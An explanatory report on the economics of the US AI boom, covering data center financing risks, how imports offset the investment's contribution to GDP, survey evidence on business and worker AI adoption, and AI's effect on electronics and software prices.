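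In the simulations, such delays mostly postpone spending rather than cancel it. But a forecast for a particular quarter can still be badly wrong if many projects slip by a year, and Brandsaas and colleagues assume that construction takes as long as it did when projects were smaller and turbines were easier to buy.

### Local opposition and speculative plans

金融界 reports that, according to the 2026 paper, some local governments have restricted data centers because of their demand for electricity and water. Peck writes that a backlash against data centers surfaced in the November midterm elections and could affect spending in the longer term. But Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, expects approved projects to sustain the boom for "the next few quarters".

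Many announced projects may also be speculative. A developer can request power at several sites while intending to build at only one, and each site may be recorded as a separate project. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that utilities and regulators are introducing special tariffs for very large customers and other measures to weed out such projects. If speculation has become more common than in the past, the historical abandonment rate of 33 percent is too low, which makes the forecasts too high.

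### Financing

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers with the cash their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five biggest to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and loans, including private credit, which comes from investment funds instead of banks. Often a separate company owns the data center and borrows against the rent the technology company has agreed to pay.

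This arrangement raises more money, but it also moves risk where outsiders can hardly see it. For example, a separate company might own an $8 billion data center and have borrowed $6 billion to build it, while the technology company that rents the site reports little debt of its own. If demand for AI is weaker than expected and the site's value falls by 30 percent, to $5.6 billion, the site is worth less than the loan. The lenders then depend entirely on the tenant's willingness to keep paying rent. Many such loans rely on the same few tenants, so they could all default at the same time.

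*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, described the risks to financial stability as moderate. It also warned that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations, and that stock prices were far higher than debt markets implied. The need for outside money has grown since then.

The published forecast ranges probably understate the risk of a sudden drop in investment. Brandsaas and colleagues let each simulated project fail independently, so the overall abandonment rate hardly changes from one simulation to the next. But a sharp rise in interest rates or a loss of confidence in AI could lead many developers to abandon projects at the same time. The yearly abandonment rate has varied between about 20 and 45 percent. At 45 percent, average investment would be 18 percent lower, which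 would reduce a projection of $880 billion to about $720 billion.

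## How much of the investment adds to US GDP

Furman's measure of data center spending reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The spending added much less than that to GDP because most of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what the United States produces.

### The import offset

According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data center spending goes to imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data center in one year, investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $50 billion, so GDP rises by the remaining $50 billion, or about 0.15 percent.

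Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next, so an investment boom can stop adding to growth while spending is still at its peak. If the company spends another $100 billion the following year, GDP stays $50 billion higher than it would otherwise be, but the spending adds nothing to that year's growth. If the company cuts back to $60 billion, the drop subtracts $20 billion from growth.

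Furman assumes a much higher import share of 75 percent overall, with close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. At that overall share, the $100 billion data center adds only $25 billion to GDP. The mix of buildings and equipment explains some of the difference. If buildings make up 30 percent of the cost, as Brandsaas and colleagues assume, Furman's shares for computers and construction average 66 percent. Furman adds that the trade data suggest a share above 75 percent, so an import share of "about half" is probably low.

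The American part of a project also comes first, and companies buy servers last, once the building is up and the racks are in place. 凤凰网's *数据中心开工放缓，美国进口拖累或推迟至2029年* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics analysis that puts the average time from the start of construction to operation at 2.6 years. The analysts expect server imports to stay high through 2028 and weaken substantially only in 2029, even if developers start far fewer projects. Construction would weaken sooner, so a slowdown in new projects could reduce GDP well before total data center investment fell much.

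### The Federal Reserve staff estimate

In their July note, Soto and colleagues estimated how much AI-related spending adds to growth each quarter. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, they estimated that such spending added about 0.73 percentage point to annualized growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that net imports of computers, peripherals and parts subtracted 0.45 point.

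The 0.73 point is the contribution after subtracting imports, so the spending contributed about 1.18 points before that subtraction. Axios also reports that the contribution would have been larger without the imports. By its figures for the previous quarter, spending added 0.75 point and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* also describes the first-quarter estimate as net of imports, but gives a contribution of 0.63 point out of growth of 1.6 percent. The figure is probably lower because it comes from an earlier release of the GDP data. Across the two first-quarter estimates, AI-related spending accounts for 35 to 39 percent of growth.

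The calculation for each category is roughly:

contribution to growth = share of GDP × annualized growth of the category

If computers make up 1 percent of GDP and investment in them rises by 5 percent in a quarter, or about 20 percent annualized, they contribute 0.2 point. Soto and colleagues add up software, data center buildings, power facilities and computers, and then subtract net imports of computers. Households buy some of the imported computers, and those belong under consumption, so the economists count only part of the imports:

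share of imports counted = capital goods imports / (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

This share comes from trade in general. Servers now dominate computer imports, so the share for computers is probably higher. If the formula gave 60 percent and the true figure were 90 percent, the import drag would be about 0.68 percentage points instead of 0.45, and the net contribution would fall from 0.73 to 0.5.

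Other choices also push the estimate up. Soto and colleagues include all software, not just software related to AI, and they do not subtract imports of separate semiconductors or of electrical and cooling equipment. In August, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compared investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and found that the two roughly canceled out except in the second quarter. Econbrowser reports that they also roughly canceled out in the revised third-quarter figures. That comparison leaves out data center construction, which is mostly American, so it probably understates the contribution to GDP. The 0.73 point is best read as a high estimate for one quarter.

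An imported server lowers measured GDP growth only if it replaces American output, or if statisticians record its arrival before they record the matching investment or inventory. Reports such as Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter* (2026), which links the slowdown to a surge in AI-related imports, can therefore mislead.

### Waugh's trade evidence

The best evidence on the size of these imports comes from *Trade in AI-Related Products*, by the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh (2026). Waugh used a language model to sort the product codes in US trade data by relevance to AI infrastructure. AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Imports of these products grew 73 percent over the two years, while all other imports grew 3 percent.

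AI-related products therefore account for about four-fifths of the growth in imports. For every $100 of total imports in 2023, AI-related imports rose from $15 to about $26, and all others rose from $85 to $87.50. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025*, likewise finds that AI-related goods drove most of the recent growth in American businesses' imported inputs.

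According to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the model marked 645 of more than 18,000 codes as highly relevant. Computing hardware accounts for about half of the imports in this category, and the rest includes networking gear, cooling systems, electrical equipment and refined copper. A lot of copper and cooling equipment goes into other buildings, so 23 percent is not the share of imports that ends up in data centers. Waugh got similar results with different instructions to the model and with a simpler matching method that did not use a model.

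Tariffs may also have widened the gap between AI-related and other imports. Bove (2026), in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, reports Waugh's estimate that, largely because of exemptions, AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 12.1 percent for other goods. But the import gap began to open in early 2024, a year before the new tariffs, so tariffs cannot be the main explanation.

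Waugh also calculated that the 2025 goods deficit of $1.2 trillion would have been about $194 billion smaller if AI-related trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. The deficit may stay large. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, point out that companies have to keep buying equipment to benefit as each new generation becomes cheaper and more powerful. Waugh told Axios (*The AI boom's hidden cost*, 2026) that the conflict between investing in AI and reducing the deficit might fade in the long run if American factories make more of the equipment.

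### Accounting contributions and causal effects

These growth figures are all accounting contributions, which measure how much of the change in GDP came from a particular kind of spending. The causal effect of the boom is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the boom. Without it, some of the electricians who now wire data centers would be working on other buildings, lenders would have more money for other borrowers, and interest rates would probably be lower.

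In September 2025, Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year, although it made up only 4 percent of GDP. Without that investment, annualized growth would have been 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Many readers took this to mean that AI had kept the economy from stagnating.

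The calculation removes the investment but leaves in place the imports that are part of it. Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion, technology investment rises by $92 billion, and $70 billion of that increase consists of imports. Technology investment then accounts for 92 percent of growth before imports are subtracted and 22 percent afterward. Imports were especially important in early 2025. S&P Global notes that computer imports had risen nearly 60 percent in a year, partly because companies were buying ahead of tariffs.

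Weak growth also inflated the percentage. Furman's figures imply total growth of little more than 1 percent. If the economy had grown 3 percent, the same increase in investment would have made up less than 40 percent of growth.

Furman did not present the 92 percent as a causal effect. Without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other activity, which Furman guessed might have replaced "about half" of what the boom contributed.

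Some of the recent data fit that reasoning. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Carollo and colleagues also think that expensive high-tech equipment may squeeze other firms' investment budgets, 金融界 reports. The decline in other investment is weak evidence that the boom displaced other projects, because tariffs and the end of an earlier wave of factory building could also have caused it.

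### Furman's simulation with the Fed's model

In November 2026, Furman estimated the causal effect directly using FRB/US, a model with 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. As he explains in *What If?*, he first adjusted every equation so that the model reproduced actual history exactly. He then removed only the data center spending above its 2015–2022 trend and solved the model again. Anthropic's Claude ran the simulations under Furman's direction.

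In the model, the buildout alone made GDP about 0.3 percent larger in the third quarter of 2026 and lowered the unemployment rate by roughly 0.1 percentage point. Including investors' gains on AI shares raises these estimates to about 0.6 percent and 0.3 percentage point.

The 0.3 percent is close to the American share of the spending, which is a quarter of 1.3 percent, or 0.33 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the import share. If half of the spending went to imports, as Carollo and colleagues estimate, and the model's result scaled in proportion, the buildout would have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, excluding any stock market effects.

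Furman warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

| Estimate | What it measures | Are imports subtracted? | Can the rest of the economy adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 percent, first half of 2025 | Share of GDP growth from information-processing equipment and software | No | No |
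| 0.73 point, first quarter of 2026 | Annualized growth from software, data centers, power facilities and computers | Partly | No |
| 0.3 percent, third quarter of 2026 | Increase in the level of GDP from above-trend data center spending | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 percent, third quarter of 2026 | The same, plus gains on AI shares | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The difference between them, about 0.3 percent of GDP, is the stock market's effect. The 0.73 point is an annualized rate for a single quarter, so it corresponds to an increase of about 0.18 percent in the level of GDP that quarter. The simulated 0.3 percent built up over more than two years.

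In a second model, the boom appears to matter more. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) estimates that without the investment boom, the tariffs of 2025 would have cut imports by 10 percent and economic activity by 0.7 percent. The 0.7 percent includes the damage from tariffs, so it is not an estimate of what AI investment added. But it shows why the boom could matter a good deal in a year when other forces were pulling the economy down.

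### The stock market and consumer spending

When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. Research suggests that each extra dollar of stock market wealth eventually raises spending by 3 to 4 cents, according to the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, econjared. At 3.5 cents, a $1 trillion gain adds $35 billion of spending, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025) reports the bank's estimate that 30 AI-linked stocks had raised annual consumer spending by about $180 billion. At the same rate, that would require a gain of roughly $5 trillion. Much of what households buy is produced in the United States, so a dollar of this spending adds more to GDP than a dollar spent on servers.

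Some estimates of the stock market's effect are much larger than Furman's. Bernstein calculates that a year's rise of more than $15 trillion in the value of the S&P 500 could eventually add over $500 billion to spending, or 1.5 percent of GDP. The $15 trillion includes gains on companies unrelated to AI, and the spending would arrive over several years. Furman's simulation also assumes that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response, which offsets part of the extra demand. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* likewise concludes that the stock market matters more than the investment, and estimates that together they add over a percentage point to GDP growth.

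AI shares then fell sharply. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

The fall makes the stock market's half of Furman's 0.6 percent less likely to last, though it does not undermine the figure itself, which describes the third quarter, before the fall. How much of the earlier gain disappears depends on how large it was. A share that rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $225 keeps $125 of its $200 gain, while one that rises from $200 to $300 and then falls to $225 keeps only $25 of its $100 gain.

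If the data center boom ended and AI shares lost all their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, according to Furman's model. So far AI shares have lost only some of their gains, and data center spending was still rising in the latest figures. Econbrowser estimates a larger effect from household wealth alone, with GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower if that wealth merely stopped growing in 2026.

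Furman's model may also understate the damage from a crash because it represents the financial system poorly, as Furman acknowledges. Falling share prices can make it harder for AI companies to raise money, which would reduce data center construction while consumers are also spending less.

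## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

Companies can recover what they spend on data centers only if customers buy a great deal of computing. Their demand depends on how many people and firms use AI, and on how much each uses it. The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Intensity of use is how often they use it, and for how much of their work. If 40 percent of workers use AI for 2 hours of a 40-hour week, AI is used in 2 percent of all working hours. That figure would double if twice as many workers used AI, or if the same workers used it for 4 hours.

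Carollo and colleagues conclude from several surveys that AI adoption is fast but mostly shallow. According to 金融界, about half of adults in a 2025 survey used AI outside work, mainly to find information and to write. In several surveys up to early 2026, more than 40 percent of workers used AI at work, and about a quarter of those workers used it every day.

Estimates of AI use among firms vary much more. The Census Bureau's survey puts adoption at about 20 percent, while other research puts it between 58 and 78 percent. Carollo and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in question wording, samples and weighting.

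### Counting firms, jobs or workers

Suppose an economy has ten firms. One has 1,000 employees and uses AI, and the other nine have 10 employees each and do not. If every firm counts equally, the adoption rate is 10 percent. If firms are weighted by employment, the rate is about 92 percent, because the firm that uses AI employs 1,000 of the 1,090 workers. If only 50 of those 1,000 employees use AI themselves, the adoption rate among workers is less than 5 percent.

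Weighting firms by employment raises the AI adoption rate because large firms are the most likely to use AI and provide most jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but provide 56 percent of jobs. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms and provide 27 percent of jobs.

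### The Census Bureau's survey

The 20 percent figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023. The bureau samples 1.2 million businesses and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, reaching each one about once every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses answered each round, roughly one in ten of those contacted. The sample mirrors the population of firms, so the headline rate mostly describes small ones.

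The Census Bureau at first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to between 17 and 18 percent. A restaurant that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

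Most of that jump therefore comes from the new question rather than from new users. The new question had the largest effect in manufacturing, where the reported rate rose by 159 percent, compared with 47 percent in professional services. Manufacturers apparently used AI more in their offices than in making their products.

Measuring growth requires comparing answers to the same question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the rate of AI use rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 20.6 percent in mid-June 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. The rate rose by about half a percentage point a month until June and by more than a full point a month afterward. This acceleration began just after Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis, and their figure of about 20 percent was out of date when the paper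 appeared.

Firms had expected slightly less AI use. Between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the earlier name was artificial intelligence (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate was 24.2 percent in the first round with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the next, which covered the two weeks to November 1.

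Growth over those four weeks was 0.4 point, compared with about one point in a typical four weeks since June. Confusion may explain some of the slowdown. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses answer "do not know", up from 10 or 11 percent at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Chance could also explain the slowdown, since even a simple random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.6 point.

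### The survey of executives

The 78 percent figure matches the US survey result that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI*. They worked with three central banks and Macquarie University in Australia to put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of firms used AI. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the share ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States, and the most common use was generating text with large language models, at 41 percent of firms.

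The American answers come from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which received 1,032 responses in November 2025. Executives chose from seven categories that included text generation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a company that used robots but no chatbot could count as an AI user. When Allen counts only large language models, the rate falls from 78 to 54 percent.

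Both of those rates weight firms by employment. If each responding firm counts equally, the rate for use of any AI is 69.4 percent, which is coincidentally close to the four-country average. Large firms still influence this figure more than they influence the Census rate, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 27 percent of the Atlanta Fed's responses and 2 percent of the Census Bureau's.

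### Why the two surveys are so far apart

Allen thinks the mix of large and small firms probably explains a considerable share of the gap. Later Census research suggests that it explains about a quarter. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an account of a Census working paper on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent.

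The Atlanta Fed's longer list of technologies could explain up to 24 more percentage points of the gap, which is the difference between its rates for any AI and for language models alone. At least 22 points would remain, because firms that tell the Census Bureau they use any AI account for 32 percent of jobs, while firms whose executives report using language models account for 54 percent.

Several things could explain the rest of the gap. An executive may know about uses that the employee filling in a government form does not. The Census Bureau's two-week limit excludes occasional use. Allen adds that businesses used to the old, narrower Census question may still answer yes only if their use is substantial, which would make the Census rate too low. Allen also says that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would make the executives' rate too high.

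Payment records provide a check on AI use that does not depend on self-reports. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to data from the payment card company Ramp. The article refers to "all businesses", but the data cover Ramp's customers, who may be more eager to adopt new software than most firms. The records also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, which would lead them to understate AI use.

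### Workers and households

Since August 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have used the Real-Time Population Survey to ask a nationally representative sample about generative AI every quarter, usually with 5,000 to 6,000 responses. The main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", doesn't specify a time period. In November 2025, about 41 percent of the workforce answered yes, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and about 50 percent of the population used generative AI outside work. Liu and Webber (2026) note in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* that more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, at work or elsewhere, by August 2025.

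These answers are strong evidence that the Census rate misses a lot of use. If 32 percent of jobs are at firms that report using AI, and nobody at other firms used it, at most 32 percent of workers would be users. Yet 41 percent said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 35 percent had done so in the previous week. The surveys cover slightly different people, because the Census Bureau asks only businesses with employees, while a survey of individuals also reaches government workers and the self-employed. Still, every employee of an AI-using firm is unlikely to use AI, so many workers probably use it at firms that did not report using it.

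Allen doubts that "shadow AI", which employees use without their employer's knowledge or approval, is still a major cause of the differences, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. But an executive can know about such use even if the person who answers the Census survey does not. Allen nevertheless considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI. Its estimate is better read as the share that recognize AI as part of how they operate.

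Household surveys can instead overstate how many people use AI, because one user is enough for the whole household to count. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57 percent of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If 35 percent of adults used AI and were spread at random among two-adult households, 58 percent of those households would include a user.

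The same survey is more informative about what people did with AI. About 35 percent of adults reported household use of AI to find information, 23 percent to generate ideas and 21 percent to help with work. Only 4.5 percent reported using AI instead of hiring someone. Use rose with income, from 40 percent of households earning less than $25,000 to 77 percent of those earning $150,000 or more.

| Source | Whose use | What counts as use | Result | Date |
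|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0 percent of firms | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| *Firm Data on AI*, US part | Firms, as reported by senior executives | Any of seven technologies | 78 percent, weighted by employment | November 2025 |
| *Firm Data on AI*, US part | Firms, as reported by senior executives | Large language models | 54 percent, weighted by employment | November 2025 |
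| Ramp payment data | Ramp's business customers | Payment for an AI product or service | More than half | September 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for the job | 41 percent | November 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults | Generative AI outside work | 50 percent | November 2025 |
| Census household survey | Households, as reported by adults | Any member, past two months | 57 percent | June 2025 |

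### How much workers and executives use it

Daily use is far less common than occasional use. In the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. Allen also cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8 percent used AI at work daily. The paper's figure of about 10 percent is between the two.

Daily use grew quickly, but no faster than use in general. A year earlier, about 9 percent of workers used generative AI daily and 31 percent used it at all, so daily users made up 29 percent of all users in both years. By this measure, the typical user's habits changed little as AI reached more people. Daily users may have done much more with AI each day, but the question did not measure that.

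Executives use AI lightly too. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than two-thirds of executives used it in a typical week, but average use was 1.5 hours, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Among American executives, 35 percent used it for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for one to five hours.

Yotzov and colleagues also found that 75 percent of executives expected their firms to use AI within three years, compared with 69 percent whose firms already did. Both figures rest on the executives' own broad definition of AI use. Because the executives expect adoption to rise only slightly, the much larger productivity gains they expect over the same three years would have to come mainly from firms that already use AI getting more out of it.

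### Firm size and industry

Adoption is highest among the largest firms. On average over the six Census rounds to October 4, 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to Willison, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the rate varies little with size, staying between 21 and 24 percent. It is slightly higher for firms with one to four employees than for those with five to 19.

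Firm age helps explain why the smallest firms keep up with larger ones in AI use. 金融界 reports that younger firms adopt AI more often, and young firms are usually small. Yotzov and colleagues also found lower use at older firms and firms with older directors. New firms can choose software and procedures with AI in mind instead of having to change existing ones, as older firms do.

Willison's updated chart of the Census data shows that, under the broader question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. These firms provide 56 percent of jobs, so if the new adopters were of average size for the group, the increase brought AI to the employers of about 6 percent of workers. Under the earlier question, the rate for these firms had slipped from about 14 percent in July 2025 to 12 percent in August. A widely shared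 chart published that September by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, but the decline did not last.

The surveys of firms and workers give different estimates of how common AI is, but they largely match on where it is common. Allen compiled the following figures, which are from late 2025.

| Industry | Share of firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | Share of workers who use generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) |
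|---|---|---|
| Information | 37 percent | 70 percent |
| Professional services | 33 percent | 62 percent |
| Finance | 30 percent | 63 percent |
| Real estate | 24 percent | 58 percent |
| Wholesale trade | 13 percent | 48 percent |
| Accommodation and food services | 8 percent | 21 percent |

The industries that use AI most do largely office work with text, numbers or code, which current AI models handle well. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports adoption rates below 10 percent in agriculture, transportation and construction. Businesses that do not plan to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their operations. About 20 percent had safety concerns, and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI can do.

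In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, slightly above the rate for all firms. Within the sector, outpatient providers, such as doctors' offices, were about twice as likely to use it as nursing homes and other residential facilities, according to Kent Applied.

### Business functions

Firms tend to use AI in a few parts of the business. Carollo and colleagues list information technology, human resources, marketing, finance and strategic management, according to 金融界. The Census Bureau asked about this in extra questions between November 17, 2025, and February 8, 2026. Garcia Luna reports that about 15 percent of firms used AI in sales and marketing, and just under 10 percent in communications and public relations. Use was also high in information technology, where much of the work is already digital, and lower in specialized functions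 such as legal work and compliance, where mistakes can be expensive.

This pattern fits the paper's finding that use is light. A manufacturer that uses AI to write product descriptions counts as an adopter even if AI has not changed how its factory runs.

Carollo and colleagues also find that relatively few firms use AI in research and development. This matters because better research can raise growth year after year. If AI cuts a company's administrative work enough to raise its output per hour by 1 percent, the gain lasts, but growth then returns to its earlier rate. If AI instead speeds up the company's research so that output per hour grows by 1.6 percent a year rather than 1.5 percent, output per hour is about 1 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps growing.

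AI could have a large effect on American research even if a low share of firms use it for research, because a small number of large companies do much of the country's private research. Restaurants and plumbing companies mostly have no research department. The few AI labs, by contrast, use AI intensively to develop their next models. To judge the effect on innovation, economists would need to know what share of research spending goes to projects that use AI.

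### Changes since June 2026

AI use has clearly spread since June. In the Census survey, the adoption rate rose by about a fifth between mid-June and the beginning of November. It is much less certain whether existing users rely on AI more than they did. The Census Bureau's main question is whether a firm used AI at all, so a company where one employee used it to draft one email gives the same answer as a company where AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write most of the code.

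The rapid growth of the AI labs' revenue suggests that some customers now use AI far more heavily. But revenue also rises when new customers sign up, when existing ones choose more expensive models, and when sales grow abroad, so it cannot show how much more heavily the typical American firm now uses AI. In July, Soto and colleagues still described use as shallow even where adoption was broad.

Agents also make hours of use a poorer measure of how intensively people use AI. An employee might spend five minutes giving an agent instructions and then leave it to work for three hours. A survey of time spent using AI might record only the five minutes, even though the agent did far more work and used far more computing power than a chatbot answering a few questions.

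Counting tokens would capture that work. Allen suggests that heavy token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. In that case, data centers could be busy and profitable while most workers still used AI only occasionally.

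## Whether AI has raised consumer prices

Data centers buy memory chips, storage and electricity that households need too, so AI can raise prices even for people who never use it. Electronics and software prices have risen since late 2025, and much of the increase in electronics prices is due to data centers. The effect on overall inflation is far smaller, with estimates for mid-2026 ranging from about 0.15 to a little over 0.2 percentage point. Problems with the official software price index make these estimates uncertain.

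Inflation is a rise in the general price level, not just in the prices of some goods. A family that pays $200 more for a laptop has $200 less to spend on restaurants and clothes. If restaurants and clothing stores respond to weaker demand by holding their prices down, laptops become more expensive relative to meals and clothes, but the general price level barely moves. Horwich notes that relative prices change all the time without necessarily leading to general inflation. Relative price changes can cause inflation if higher costs spread to many other products, or if total spending grows faster than the economy's capacity to produce. In the short run, though, a big increase in one category pushes up the price index because few businesses cut their prices quickly.

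### From memory chips to laptops

Carollo and colleagues attribute the price increases to the data center boom. Demand for memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards has exceeded what factories can produce, so prices for these parts have jumped. Electronics makers pay more for them and so charge more for their products. Software has also become more expensive, which the economists think may partly reflect new AI features. They write that these effects together have been "large enough to boost headline inflation".

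The evidence is strongest for electronic components. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, reports that U.S. producers of semiconductors and other components charged 26 percent more in April 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 1984. The world price of flash memory, which stores data in phones and flash drives, more than doubled in a year. Supply responds slowly, and a few companies control most of it. According to Soto and colleagues, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers.

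The effect of a part's price on the price of a product depends on the part's share of the cost. If a $1,000 laptop contains $50 worth of memory and the price of memory rises fivefold, the laptop costs $200 more to make, or 20 percent of its price. JPMorgan economists expected the prices of some memory chips to rise that much between 2024 and the end of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). In June, Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent and blamed memory and storage costs. Microsoft, Sony, Dell and HP raised prices too. Companies always have an incentive to blame their suppliers, but a fivefold rise in memory prices could account for increases of about the size Apple made.

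Most of those announcements came too late to affect the paper's main price figure, which ends in March. According to 金融界, PCE prices for video, audio, photographic and information-processing equipment and media rose nearly 8 percent in the twelve months to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. The official annual index, in FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures*, also shows the earlier decline, averaging 2.8 percent a year between 2022 and 2025 but slowing to 0.8 percent in 2025. Software and storage devices were major drivers of the increase up to March, and the higher laptop prices came on top of it.

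### From one category to the whole index

Each category affects inflation in proportion to its weight in the index, so even a record price increase in a small category adds little. "Computer software and accessories" makes up slightly more than 1 percent of the PCE index. O'Trakoun reports that its price rose 14.5 percent in the year to May 2026, the most since records began in 1977, and that this added more than 0.15 percentage point to headline inflation. With a weight of 1.1 percent, the contribution is 1.1 × 0.145, or about 0.16 percentage point.

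Software is only part of the category in the paper. If the whole category made up 2 percent of consumer spending, for example, an 8 percent rise in its prices would add 0.16 percentage point to inflation. Inflation would be 0.22 point higher than if those prices had fallen 3 percent for another year.

An effect of this size is consistent with both the paper's statement that AI boosted headline inflation and 金融界's report that the paper's authors consider the effect noticeable but limited. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the index, publishes inflation to one decimal place, so 0.15 point is enough to change the published figure. But without that 0.15 point, an inflation rate of 3.5 percent would still be above 3.3 percent.

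A much larger figure has also circulated. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, found that software added about two-thirds of a percentage point to core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. That is an annualized rate. Software prices rose about 20 percent in those four months, which would come to 73 percent if they kept rising at that pace for a year. For such large changes, simple multiplication overstates the contribution, so the economists used logarithms:

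contribution = average weight × ln(new price / old price) = 1.2 × ln(1.731) = 0.66 point

Software's weight here is 1.2 percent because the core index covers less spending, which makes software a larger share of it. Over the twelve months to March, software added only about 0.1 point to core inflation, because its price was still falling for part of that time. The twelve-month figure better measures how much more consumers were paying, while the annualized figure shows how abruptly the trend changed.

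### How much of the software increase is real

Higher flash drive prices account for some of the measured rise in software prices. Until BEA revised its method in 2026, it took software prices from the consumer price index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles. The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, while the PCE category contains only software and online services. Barbarino and colleagues checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that their average price had risen about 70 percent since November 2025. They estimate that flash drives and discs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the category's increase, depending on their weight in it.

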